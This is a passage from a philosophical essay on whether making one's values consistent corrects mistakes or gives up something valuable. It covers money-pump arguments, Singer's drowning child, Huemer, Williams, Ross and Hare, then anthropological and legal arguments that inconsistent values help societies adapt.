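| Dinner with friends | 7 | 8 |
| A walk with a neighbour | 5 | 5 |
| An evening of television alone | 3 | 1 |
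| A lifetime alone in a machine that produces bliss | 1,000 | 0 |
| A lifetime of joyless devotion to friends | 0 | 1,000 |

Both theories rank dinner above the walk and the walk above television. If she tests them only on ordinary evenings, they agree on all three pairs, and she could easily believe that either theory describes what she has always valued. When she adds the two extreme lives, they disagree on seven of the ten pairs, because the pleasure theory puts the machine first and the devoted life last, while the friendship theory does the opposite.

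The distance between a coherent system and a person's ordinary values therefore depends on how she weights the cases. If she weights them by how often they come up, the distance may be close to zero, because she will spend many evenings with friends and will probably never see a bliss machine. If she weights them by how much is at stake, the two extreme lives matter far more than all those evenings. Her own judgement is also least certain about those lives, so it gives her little help in choosing between the theories. Alexander concludes that finding a morality for a future of extreme technological possibilities is harder than describing the one people already use.

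## Would the changes be corrections or losses?

A person who makes her values consistent has to change some of them. This is an improvement if the old values contained mistakes, but if they were sound, she has given up something worth keeping for the sake of consistency. The simplest argument for making the change is that inconsistent values can lose her money.

### Paying to end up where you started

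Suppose the flat-hunter who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A is renting flat A. Her landlord owns all three flats and charges $1 per move, which is less than any of the moves is worth to her.

1. She prefers C to A, so she pays $1 and moves to C.
2. She prefers B to C, so she pays $1 and moves to B.
3. She prefers A to B, so she pays $1 and moves back to A.

She now has the flat she started with and is $3 poorer, and the landlord can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean charges a new professor $20 for each change of contract and collects $60 before handing back the original one.

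Someone who knew about all three offers in advance would pay once, move to C and stop. She would realise that moving to B leads back to A with $3 less, and she prefers C to that.

But the landlord can adapt. This time he announces three different offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Pay $1 to stay in A.
2. Move from A to B for free.
3. Move from A to C for free.

If she reached the last offer, she would take C. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between B and paying $1 to stay in A. She prefers A even at that price, so she pays for a flat she could have kept for nothing. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that an argument of this kind need not assume that people would keep reasoning well after a foolish choice.

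She could also resolve to refuse every offer. Gustafsson replies that when the last offer came, she would have to turn down a flat she preferred, only because she had planned to refuse it. If she changed her preferences to avoid this, she would be making the correction that the argument recommends. He also thinks it doesn't matter that few people will meet such a landlord, because the story is meant to reveal a fault in her preferences.

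The argument is convincing because it relies only on her own standards. She thinks flat A with less money is worse than flat A, yet her preferences lead her to choose it. But the argument doesn't show which of the three preferences she should change.

### Whether people must rank everything

Gustafsson thinks money pumps also count against people who can't rank two options. Decision theorists call a person's preferences complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) uses the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If a woman can't rank them, even when someone adds a dollar to one, her preferences are incomplete.

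If she owns the egg, she might swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Her preferences don't force her to make both swaps, however, so Gustafsson constructs a series of offers that he thinks would leave her no choice. Again, accepting any offer ends the series:

1. Pay $1 to keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg.
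3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. So if she refuses the third, she risks ending up with the album minus $1, with no chance of anything she prefers to the album. Gustafsson argues that taking such a risk is irrational, so she would accept the third offer. At the second offer she would then be choosing between the album and the egg minus $2, and might choose either. So if she refuses the first offer, she risks ending up with the egg minus $2, with no chance of anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. She therefore pays $1 to keep her own egg.

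Thornley asked whether advanced AI systems would have to behave as if they maximised expected utility, but his reply also applies to people. The woman can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she refuses the album at the third offer, she won't accept the album minus $1 at the fourth. She can then refuse to pay at every stage and end up with either the egg or the album. As long as she knows the offers in advance and her preferences aren't circular, the policy never makes her act against a preference.

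Gustafsson, who had already considered policies like this, asks why, at the last offer, she should care about an album she can no longer have for free. His question is a good reason to doubt that rationality requires the policy. But she can still choose to follow it without giving up anything she prefers. So people whose preferences run in a circle have a reason to change them, while people who can't rank some options only need to remember what they have refused.

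Many decision theorists never thought that rationality required complete preferences. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann among those who argued against the requirement. Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*).

There is also an argument for complete rankings that doesn't use money pumps. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, imagine that a coin will decide the careers of two people, and that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable:

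| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann is an artist, Ben is a banker | Ann is a banker, Ben is an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both are artists, each with a slightly higher salary | Both are bankers |

Each lottery gives each person an even chance of either career, but the artist's life is slightly better in Lottery 2. So Lottery 2 seems better for both of them. Yet each of its outcomes is incomparable with each outcome of Lottery 1, which suggests that it can't be better overall. Anyone who thinks the careers are incomparable has to give up one of these judgements. Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural choice is to accept that a lottery can be better even if none of its outcomes is better. That is a real drawback, but a person can accept it without ranking the two careers.

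Money pumps may count against other common attitudes. Gustafsson describes one that works on people who give the usual answers to the Allais problem. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) describes another for people who prefer known odds to unknown ones, such as a patient who would rather have an operation with a 50 per cent success rate than an untested one. If all the pumps are sound, becoming consistent would change much more than a few circular preferences.

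### The child in the pond

The moral version of the argument starts from the principle that similar cases should be judged the same way. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin his clothes, but nearly everyone agrees he must save the child. Yet people spend the price of those clothes on luxuries when the money could save a child in another country. Singer thought distance makes no moral difference, and he concluded that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance".

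Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, presents the problem as a conflict between three claims that most people find plausible:

1. Refusing to save the child in the pond is seriously wrong.
2. Refusing to donate to famine relief is not seriously wrong.
3. How conspicuous someone's suffering is makes no difference to the duty to help them.

The philosopher Peter Unger argued that people judge the cases differently only because the child in the pond is more conspicuous. If he is right, these claims conflict. Singer and Unger give up the second claim.

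Giving it up has large consequences. Someone who had already donated most of her income would still have to save the next drowning child she passed, and if the cases are alike, she would also have to go on donating. Huemer notes that on this view, failing to give away almost everything is morally comparable to murder, and that this isn't obviously easier to believe than that one of the other claims is false. A sceptic might decline to choose which claim to give up.

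Consistency alone doesn't favour Singer either, because someone who walked past the pond and never gave to charity would be consistent too. The argument persuades people because they are surer about the pond than about their spending. They could also look for a different distinction, such as that drowning children are rare while the need for aid never ends, so a duty to help in rare emergencies wouldn't take over a person's life. That distinction is harder to use as an excuse for giving nothing.

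Suppose a woman finds that she ignores famine only because it is far away, and is confident that distance doesn't matter. If she starts donating, she has corrected a mistake by her own standards, as the flat-hunter does when she breaks her circle. But her values have also changed, since strangers' needs now outweigh pleasures she used to enjoy with a clear conscience.

### Using common sense to revise common sense

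Henry Sidgwick tried to show that common-sense morality leads to a principle that can be used to revise it. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he examined familiar rules and found that they did not settle difficult cases. People agree that they should keep promises, for example, but are unsure whether to keep one that was made because of a false statement, or one that would now harm the person it was made to.

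Sidgwick thought that a few abstract principles remained clear under the same scrutiny. One principle was that no person's good matters more than anyone else's from "the point of view of the Universe". He argued that utilitarianism could explain both the everyday rules and the exceptions people already make. Keeping promises usually does good because people rely on them, and people mostly doubt whether they must keep a promise when doing so would do less good or even harm. So people who trust common sense have some reason to trust utilitarianism, and can use it where common sense is unclear or mistaken.

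This can seem like cheating, because if common sense is unreliable enough to need correction, its agreement with a principle is weak evidence for that principle. But people have improved other kinds of judgement this way. They first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt, and later trusted them over their own hands because thermometers agreed with each other and predicted when water would freeze or boil. No moral theory has a similar record, so Sidgwick's argument depends on how strongly a theory's fit with most of our convictions supports using it to correct the rest.

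### Fitting the errors

Scientists face the same problem when their measurements contain errors. Suppose a spring stretches by exactly 2 centimetres for each kilogram hung from it. A student who doesn't know this takes four slightly inaccurate measurements. She fits a cubic curve that passes through all four, and also finds the straight line that fits them best. She then uses both to predict how far the spring will stretch under heavier weights.

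| Weight (kg) | True stretch (cm) | Measurement | Curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.05 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.95 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.85 |
| 5 | 10 | | 4.5 | 9.75 |
| 6 | 12 | | −6.2 | 11.65 |

The straight line misses every measurement but predicts the new cases well. The curve fits every measurement because it also fits the errors, which statisticians call overfitting, and it predicts that a weight of 6 kilograms will make the spring shorter. If moral convictions are like these measurements, a theory that agrees with all of them probably includes some mistakes, and a simpler theory that contradicts a few may be closer to the truth.

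The comparison assumes that the truth is simple, as it is for springs, but nobody has independent evidence that moral truth is simple. It also assumes that the errors are random. The student's measurements are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so a straight line averages out the errors. If her ruler had been bent, both lines would have been wrong.

Huemer thinks many moral errors are systematic, like those of a bent ruler. Evolution may have biased people towards their own children, culture towards local customs, and self-interest towards convenient conclusions. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that if such influences have contaminated our convictions, reflection can't help, because we can only judge some of those convictions by others. Huemer answers with an example in which six people witness a robbery. Two give the same number for the getaway car's licence plate, and the other four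 give four different numbers. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but a detective who questioned them separately can still trust the two who agree. If the witnesses chose six-character numbers at random, the chance that any two would pick the same wrong one is about 1 in 145 million.

The detective would be much less confident if the two had talked to each other first. People learn their morals from one another, so their convictions may agree because they share a bias. Huemer therefore also distrusts convictions that favour the person who holds them, flatter their own society or would have helped their ancestors reproduce. He expects this to change a great deal. For example, he thinks people should reject most of conventional sexual morality, apart from what follows from benevolence and respect for others.

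#### Convictions about the form of a theory

Huemer most trusts what he calls formal intuitions. These limit which judgements can go together, but they aren't themselves judgements that anything is good or bad. Transitivity is one example. Another is that if one act is wrong, and a second act is wrong given that someone does the first, then doing both is wrong.

He uses these to question the common belief that it can be wrong to harm one person even if this helps others slightly more. Suppose someone can perform either or both of these acts, and that each involves a harm of the forbidden kind:

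| | Effect on Ann | Effect on Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First act | −1 | +2 |
| Second act | +2 | −1 |
| Both acts | +1 | +1 |

Each act harms one person to give the other a slightly greater benefit, so the common belief implies that each is wrong. The formal rule then implies that doing both is wrong, even though the two acts together benefit Ann and Ben and harm nobody.

Huemer doesn't claim that this refutes the common belief. One could reply that the second act is no longer wrong after the first, because it repays Ann at the expense of someone who has just gained from her loss. Huemer also accepts that formal intuitions don't produce a moral theory on their own. Some philosophers have questioned even transitivity, as Temkin did with his example about torture and mosquito bites.

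### Words that describe and judge at once

People who fear a loss often start from a different view of what a value is. Suppose a man sells a friend's secret to a newspaper. Another friend calls this treachery. A utilitarian says that it caused more suffering than happiness. They agree that it was wrong, but the word "treachery" also identifies what kind of wrong it was and implies that there was a trust to betray. Philosophers call concepts like treachery, courage, cruelty and gratitude thick, because they both describe and evaluate. "Good", "right" and "ought" are thin, because they describe little of what an act is like.

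In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams argued that ethical theorists prefer thin concepts because they want a few general considerations that apply everywhere. He thought theorists assume that people have too many ethical ideas, some of which may be prejudices. He believed modern people have "not too many but too few", and should keep as many as they can. He had already argued that an overridden obligation can leave regret, and he thought theory leaves people fewer words for what they have lost.

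If the friend starts to think of treachery as one more way of causing suffering, she will be using a concept that once helped her notice broken trust as a rule of thumb for predicting pain. Like the man who came to value promises only as a means to happiness, she may go on making the same judgments for years.

Thick concepts can also contain prejudices. People once used "unchaste" and "dishonoured" to both describe and condemn women, and anyone who used these words without question had already accepted the condemnation. In *Why Practice Needs Ethical Theory* (2000), Martha Nussbaum argues more broadly that people who reject ethical theory fall back on custom, religion or economics instead of seeing each situation freshly. These contain unexamined theories of their own. An explicit theory, she argues, gives people a way to challenge their worst habits.

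Williams could accept much of this. He welcomed criticism of racism and sexism, but thought people could expose false beliefs and self-serving excuses without a general theory. Nussbaum didn't think a theory had to be a set of rules or reduce all values to one. Her defence of theory therefore supports explicit and consistent reasoning better than having only a few principles. Someone could use it to reject the concept "unchaste" and keep "treachery".

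### What rules leave out

John McDowell doubted that anyone could write down what a good person knows. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he argued that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong. For example, a kind person might follow a rule of telling friends the truth about their work until a friend showed her a poem on the day of his father's funeral. She could add an exception for grief, but another grieving friend might want an honest opinion more than ever. McDowell thought a kind person recognises what kindness requires in each situation, and that no set of rules could replace this ability.

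Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Moral Reasons* (1993), arguing that a consideration that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another. Suppose you borrow a book from a friend and then learn that he stole it from a library. Dancy thinks you have no reason at all to return it to him, not even one outweighed by a stronger reason to return it to the library. His view, that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles, is called particularism.

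Someone who believes in principles can answer that the original rule was incomplete. The rule "Return what you borrow, if it was the lender's to lend" covers the stolen book. In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that principles can include such conditions, so Dancy's examples don't show that there are no principles. But if there is always another condition to add, the list of principles will grow too long to be much of a system. Dancy's argument is therefore a stronger objection to systematicity than to consistency.

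Anyone who relies on seeing what each case requires faces a more serious problem. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments judged the same case differently depending on which case they had seen before it. Presumably each verdict seemed right at the time. McDowell could say that a truly good person wouldn't be affected by the order. But people who want to check whether they are responding to the case or to the order have few ways to do so, and one of them is to compare their verdicts with a general rule.

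### Fit before simplicity

W. D. Ross accepted that people should look for general principles, but he refused to give up firm convictions just to have fewer principles. In *The Right and the Good*, he wrote that it is "more important that our theory fit the facts than that it be simple". He imagined that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would let him produce 1,001 units for someone else. If the only duty is to do the most good, he must break the promise. Ross thought that hardly anyone would believe this. He concluded that keeping promises matters in itself, although a great enough benefit can outweigh it.

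Ross used "the facts" to mean what thoughtful people believe on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view of reflective equilibrium, in which people must reject even the most elegant theory if it disagrees with their considered judgements. Large changes are still possible. Michael DePaul defends a version of the method that allows for something like a conversion, in which a person comes to see most moral questions differently. But she has to be convinced of the new view, and its simplicity isn't enough reason to adopt it.

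Ross compared moral convictions to sense perceptions, as Huemer does, and accepted that some are illusions. He thought that people should reject a conviction only when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better. He and Huemer agree that convictions are evidence but disagree about how reliable they are. In the spring example, the straight line misses one measurement by 0.45 centimetres. If the student knew that her ruler was accurate to a tenth of a centimetre, she would have to conclude that the straight line was wrong, however simple it was. Ross trusted reflective convictions about promises as she would trust that ruler, whereas Huemer places that kind of trust in formal intuitions and suspects that many everyday convictions are unreliable.

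### Keeping ordinary values for daily use

R. M. Hare tried to avoid choosing between a simple theory and ordinary convictions. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished two levels of moral thought. People usually think at the intuitive level, where they follow firm habits such as keeping promises and being loyal to friends. When those habits conflict, or when they decide which habits to teach, people can move to the critical level, which Hare thought was utilitarian.

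In one of Hare's examples, a man has promised to take his children on a picnic when an old friend, in town for a single afternoon, asks to be shown round Oxford. Both duties are real at the intuitive level. At the critical level, the man can work out which choice would be best for everyone involved. Hare thought that only an archangel with perfect knowledge and no selfish tendencies could think critically all the time. Humans who tried would make mistakes and invent excuses, so a utilitarian has good reason to preserve most ordinary values and to feel bad about violating them.

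If Hare is right, a person could have a simple theory and lose almost nothing in everyday life. She would still notice treachery, hate it and keep her promises without calculating. When she is with a friend, loyalty seems to matter for its own sake, but when she thinks critically, she regards it as a useful habit that she would drop if another worked better. Williams doubted that she could keep both attitudes in one mind, and thought that if she believed the second, her loyalty would no longer be the same. Sidgwick had considered whether utilitarians should sometimes keep their reasoning to themselves, and Williams called the idea of a reflective elite managing everyone else's morals "Government House utilitarianism".

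People sometimes combine the two attitudes. A doctor can be horrified by the thought of operating without consent and also believe that the rule requiring consent exists because it keeps patients safer. It is harder to hold both attitudes toward a marriage. Hare's proposal is therefore most convincing for rules that people already regard as protecting something else. It also preserves ordinary values only where they lead to good results. In unusual cases, a person who has time to think and little reason to fear her own bias would follow the theory instead, and these are the cases where a simple theory and ordinary convictions are most likely to disagree.

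### Evidence or the thing itself

If convictions are evidence about something else, a person who drops a false one loses nothing of value, just as the student loses nothing by ignoring a bad measurement. But Williams's worry about loyalty makes sense even if nobody can say what loyalty is evidence of. On Williams's view, convictions and concepts are part of what people are trying to preserve.

Huemer believes that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, and argues that only people who share this belief can justify large changes to their values. Without such facts, he says, nothing counts as a bias that leads people away from the truth. In his view, people who don't share it can at most look for the consistent set of values closest to the ones they have.

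This underestimates how much people can change by their own standards. The woman who started donating to famine relief only needed to care more about treating distant and nearby children alike than about her luxuries. She could do that without believing in independent moral facts. The flat-hunter can also break her circle of preferences because she would rather not lose money, whatever she thinks about the nature of morality.

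The two views give different answers when a person gives up a conviction that doesn't conflict with anything else she cares about. In the example with two rival principles, a woman gave up her belief that a health budget should go where it saves the most lives, only because her theory didn't explain it. If convictions are evidence and the truth is likely to be simple, she may have been right to suspect that the belief was an error. If her convictions are what she was trying to preserve, the change gave her only a shorter list of principles, and she no longer cares about lives she could have saved.

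## Do inconsistent values help societies last?

A person who drops a sound conviction to make her values consistent may also deprive other people of a benefit. Several lawyers, anthropologists and political theorists have argued that societies work better, or survive longer, when their members' values don't fit together. Their arguments cover both people whose own values contradict each other and people who are each consistent but value different things. Making every individual consistent would end the first condition but not necessarily the second, so it matters which one helps society.

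### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

Judges on a panel often have to decide cases together even though they disagree about basic principles. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that they can usually do this by agreeing on a result and a modest reason for it, without pressing each other for a deeper justification.

One of Sunstein's examples is the United States Sentencing Commission, which wrote guidelines for federal judges in the 1980s. Some people wanted punishments to match what offenders deserved, and others wanted whatever would best prevent crime. Stephen Breyer, a member of the commission, explained in 1988 that it had given up trying to choose between these aims. It worked mainly from the sentences judges had been giving, using data on about 10,000 cases. Supporters of either aim could accept the results as a reasonable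 starting point.

Sunstein thought such agreements help people live together because the losing side loses only one decision. Nobody has told them that their whole view of justice is wrong, and they can hope to win the next case. But such an agreement may preserve an injustice. If judges had been punishing some offenders too harshly, guidelines based on past averages would keep those punishments too harsh.

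Agreements of this kind also tend to break down in unusual cases. Suppose three neighbours oppose a mine that would destroy a forest, each for a different reason:

| Reason for protecting the forest | A mine would destroy it | The mine would also pay to save two larger forests |
|---|---|---|
| People enjoy it | Against | For |
| Its animals have a right to their home | Against | Against |
| God entrusted it to the village | Against | Unsure |

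They can campaign together for years without discovering how much they disagree, yet none of them is inconsistent. Their agreement shows that a group can do without a shared theory, but it gives no reason to think that contradictions within one person's values are useful.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of political justice, each for their own reasons. He contrasted this with a truce, such as the one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, which lasts only while neither side is strong enough to win. Rawls thought that deep conflicts call for more abstract principles, whereas Sunstein thought that people who can't agree on an abstract principle can often still agree on a case.

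Part of Rawls's explanation of how a truce could turn into a consensus was that most people's beliefs are only loosely organised. Someone may come to value a tolerant constitution because it works well, before asking whether it fits his religion. If he later notices a conflict, he may adjust his religious views and keep the constitution. A believer who had systematised his faith at the start might instead have concluded that he had a duty to suppress heresy. Loosely organised beliefs within individuals can help in this way without being contradictory, since beliefs that leave a question open don't contradict any answer to it.

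### Taking turns between values

Some conflicts are harder to leave unresolved because somebody will die whatever people decide. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt studied how societies distribute goods such as scarce medical treatment. Every method violates some value. Selling the treatment favours the rich, letting a committee choose means declaring some lives more deserving than others, and drawing lots ignores both need and merit. They thought societies cope by changing methods, with each change reaffirming the value that the previous method had damaged.

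They discussed kidney dialysis, which keeps people with kidney failure alive. In the early 1960s, a hospital programme in Seattle had far more patients than machines, so a committee of seven citizens chose who would get treatment, considering things like income, marriage and occupation. When *Life* magazine described the committee in 1962, many readers were appalled. Ten years later, Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it, in keeping with the belief that no life has a price. But the programme soon cost much more than Congress had expected, and kidneys for transplant were still scarce.

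Calabresi and Bobbitt also noticed that societies often decide how much treatment to provide separately from who receives it. A government can set a limited budget with little publicity, and doctors can then spare no expense on each patient they accept. This lets people keep saying that life is priceless while they vote for budgets that put a price on it. Like the people in Tetlock's studies who refused taboo trade-offs, they avoid seeing the contradiction. But this arrangement is less honest, and Calabresi and Bobbitt recognised honesty as a value too.

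In *Managing Value Conflict in Public Policy* (2004), David Thacher and Martin Rein called this kind of alternation "cycling" and treated it as one of several alternatives to balancing conflicting values. A government can also make a separate institution responsible for each value, or compare each new conflict with similar past ones.

American child protection law has followed a similar pattern. A 1980 law required states to make reasonable efforts to keep families together. A 1997 law put more weight on children's safety and made it quicker to end parents' rights. In 2018, Congress shifted back by paying for services that help children stay at home.

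Alternating between two values can be wasteful. Suppose the benefit from each value is the square root of the effort spent on it, and there are 100 units of effort a year. Spending all 100 on one value produces a benefit of 10, while spending 50 on each produces about 14 in total, so a steady balance produces more than alternating. Thacher and Rein reply that two values may have no common scale on which to calculate a balance. An agency may also be unable to pursue two opposed aims well at once. But if officials leave a child with a violent parent in one phase, a change of policy ten years later does nothing for that child.

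The people involved needn't be inconsistent either. Policy will alternate if voters with fixed but different views take turns winning elections. Even a voter who is alarmed by each extreme may consistently want something in between.

### Two political ideals in the Kachin hills

A clearer case of individuals using contradictory values comes from anthropology. *Los sistemas políticos de la región montañosa de Birmania* (Leach, 1964), the Spanish edition of a study published in English in 1954, describes two opposed ideals among the Kachin, hill farmers in north-east Burma. One came from the Shan, valley rice growers ruled by hereditary princes. The other, called gumlao, was egalitarian and rejected chiefs. Most Kachin communities followed a compromise called gumsa, which had chiefs and ranks but also bound chiefs to their followers through kinship.

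Supporters of gumsa and gumlao used the same political words but made different assumptions about how the things those words referred to were related. Ambitious people could use this to their advantage. Leach reports that a man might take the names and titles of a Shan prince to support his claim to be an aristocrat, and then appeal to gumlao equality to avoid paying dues to his own chief. Identity was just as flexible. In 1930, a retired chief aged 79 told an official inquiry that his family had become Shan and Buddhist some 70 years earlier. He still counted himself a member of a Kachin lineage.

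The contradictions also helped whole communities change. A gumsa chief who grew powerful was tempted to behave like a Shan prince and treat his relatives as subjects, which gave them a reason to rebel in the name of equality. But egalitarian villages struggled to stay equal, because Kachin custom ranked a wife's family above her husband's. Leach thought communities moved back and forth between the two ideals over several generations.

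This is good evidence that contradictory norms make change easier, but not that they make a society last. Leach found that political units in the area ranged from a village of four households that insisted on its independence to a Shan state with 49 sub-states. These units were very unstable, and over 130 years small ones had merged and large ones had broken up. In his account, the ideas people used to argue about rank did persist. He also claimed that inconsistencies in the way rituals express social structure are necessary for any society to work properly, but evidence from one region can't establish that.

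The evidence from that region is also thinner than the book's reputation suggests. *Edmund Ronald Leach* (Tambiah, 1998) reports that Leach spent nine months in a Kachin village in 1939 and 1940. He lost his notes, photographs and draft during the Japanese invasion, rewrote the draft from memory, and lost the new version too. Leach says most of the facts in his book came from earlier publications.

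Later scholars have also questioned the theory. In *Being and Becoming Kachin*, a review of a history by Mandy Sadan, Fiskesjö calls the idea of oscillation a failure. He prefers Jonathan Friedman's account from the 1970s, in which ideals and material conditions together build a hierarchy and then bring it down. He also agrees with Sadan that Leach ignored the political influence of Burmese Buddhism. David Nugent argued in 1982 that egalitarian revolts followed upheavals in regional trade and politics. Leach was unmoved, and complained that Friedman had rewritten his book without regard for the facts.

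If the critics are right, outside events may explain the revolts better than contradictory ideals do. It is also unclear which society is supposed to have lasted. According to Fiskesjö's summary of Sadan's history, "Kachin" became an established name for this group of peoples only in the colonial period, partly through service in the British army. These objections weaken the story of the man with the Shan title less, because it depends only on both ideals being available to him.

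### Concepts that work because they are confused

While the Kachin aristocrat could switch between two ideals, Gellner's *Concepts and society* (1970), first published in 1962, describes how a single concept can combine incompatible ideas. Gellner imagined a society that uses the word "boble" for anyone who is brave, wise and generous, but also for anyone who holds a certain rank, however badly he behaves. People there think of this as one quality. Gellner thought this confusion lets the upper class enjoy the prestige of virtues it doesn't have to practise. An anthropologist who charitably decided that the word has two meanings, and that nobody is confused, would miss this.

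Gellner found a real example among Berber tribes in the Atlas mountains of Morocco, who had little central government and relied on holy men to settle their disputes. The tribes believed that God chose these men and showed his favour by making them prosperous and generous. Gellner argued that the tribes themselves chose the holy men without realising it. A holy man could afford to be generous because people brought him their disputes and donations. If everyone had understood this, the loser of a dispute might have looked for another holy man.

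In *The concept of cultural translation in British social anthropology*, an essay from the 1980s, Asad (2009) objects that Gellner gives the anthropologist the final say over what other people mean. A Berber who accepted Gellner's translation would no longer be thinking as a Muslim tribesman. This is a strong objection to the claim that the tribesmen's words about God really refer to the people. It is a weaker objection to Gellner's causal claim, since donations could make a man look favoured by God whatever the tribesmen mean by "favoured by God". In that case, though, the example shows that a false belief can be useful, and a false belief isn't the same as a contradiction.

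Anthropologists disagree about how to tell whether a foreign belief is contradictory. *Some problems about rationality* (Lukes, 1967) discusses the Nuer of Sudan, who say that twins are birds. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard explained that they don't mean this literally. They associate both twins and birds with Spirit, so calling a twin a bird expresses the twin's special relationship with God. Gellner worried that anyone determined to interpret beliefs this charitably could never find a contradiction, and would overlook what he called "the social role of absurdity".

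Evans-Pritchard did report a contradiction among the Azande, another African people. As Lukes describes it, they believed that men inherited witchcraft through the male line, and that examining a dead man's intestines could prove he had been a witch. Members of a clan were related through the male line, so proof against one man should have counted against his whole clan. The Azande could follow this argument but didn't accept its conclusion. The philosopher Peter Winch replied that only a European would push Azande ideas to a contradiction, because the Azande themselves weren't trying to build a theory.

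Evans-Pritchard's own explanation was that the Azande had no theoretical interest in the question and never had to face it in daily life. If so, the contradiction survived because it caused little trouble. That is a simpler explanation than any hidden benefit, and it may apply to many contradictions in people's values.

### Turning a contradiction against an injustice

Gellner's "boble" protects an unfair privilege, but critics can also use the word to tell a cowardly lord that he isn't really boble. Reformers have often appealed to their opponents' professed values in this way. In 1852, an audience in New York State was celebrating the Declaration of Independence, which says that all men are created equal. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked them what the Fourth of July could mean to a slave.

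The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal built a theory of reform on this contradiction in *An American Dilemma* (1944). He thought most white Americans sincerely believed in liberty and equal opportunity but also held more specific attitudes that supported discrimination. False beliefs about Black people helped them avoid noticing the conflict. Myrdal expected education to remove those beliefs and expose the conflict. He thought people would then tend to favor their general ideals, because they could defend those openly.

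Frank Westie tested part of this theory in Indianapolis in a study published in 1965. White residents were much more likely to endorse general statements about equal opportunity than to accept a Black supervisor or neighbour. This confirms that many individuals held both sets of values, but not that the conflict troubled them enough to change their behaviour. The sociologist Oliver Cox had argued in 1948 that Myrdal paid too little attention to the economic interests behind racism.

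People can also remove a contradiction by giving up the better value. In 1861, Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the Confederacy, said that the founders of the United States had been wrong to assume the equality of races, and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. His position was more consistent than that of a slaveholder who revered the Declaration of Independence, which made it harder to argue against him from his own values. The political scientist Rogers Smith argued in 1993 that racial hierarchy had long been a separate American tradition with its own intellectual defenders, not merely a failure to live up to the ideal of equality.

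In *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe how people use inconsistencies in everyday arguments. When one person points out that another has judged two similar cases differently, the other must find a relevant difference or change one of the verdicts. Neither needs a general theory, and both rely largely on their feelings about the cases. For example, a man who disapproves of gay couples may learn that the sister he admires is gay. He can't easily think worse of her, so he may come to think better of gay couples. Kumar and two colleagues argued in 2020 that experiences like this help explain why attitudes to gay people improved so quickly in the United States.

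Contradictions in a society's values help reformers only because people dislike being inconsistent. If Douglass's audience hadn't minded, they could have agreed with everything he said and changed nothing. A society with contradictory values is therefore easier to improve than one whose values are consistently unjust. But the improvement comes from resolving the contradiction, and a society that had treated people equally from the start wouldn't have needed that improvement.

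### Keeping a mixed stock of values

Contradictory values could also be useful to a society if nobody knows which ones it will need in the future. The anthropologist Michael Thompson and the political scientist Marco Verweij have developed a version of this argument from Mary Douglas's work. They distinguish people who trust rules and experts, people who trust markets and competition, and people who trust small communities of equals. (A further group, the fatalists, expect nothing to work.) Each group notices dangers that the others miss. The two argue in *Clumsy Solutions for a Complex World* (2006) that policies combining several of these outlooks tend to work better than "elegant" ones based on a single outlook.

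Verweij's main example is the Rhine. After a fire at a chemical warehouse near Basel in 1986 poisoned the river, the countries along it agreed on a clean-up programme that was not legally binding. Governments set targets, companies found cheap ways to meet them, and environmental groups kept up the pressure. Verweij compared this with the North American Great Lakes, where the laws were stricter but companies and regulators spent more time fighting each other. He found that companies on the Rhine had done more to cut their pollution.

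The comparison involves only two cases, which differ in many other ways. It also concerns different groups of people, each of which could be entirely consistent. Verweij and Thompson recommend that nobody should win outright.

Evolutionary biologists have a more exact argument for variety. Suppose some families in a region welcome strangers and others avoid them. In a generation with plenty of trade, the number of welcoming families doubles and the number of wary ones falls to 40 per cent of what it was. In a generation with a plague, the reverse happens. Starting with 100 families, one generation of each kind has these results:

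| | Start | After trade | After plague |
|---|---|---|---|
| All welcoming | 100 | 200 | 80 |
| All wary | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Half of each, rebalanced every generation | 100 | 120 | 144 |

After 20 generations that alternate in this way, each uniform population has shrunk to about 11 families, while the mixed one has grown to more than 3,800.

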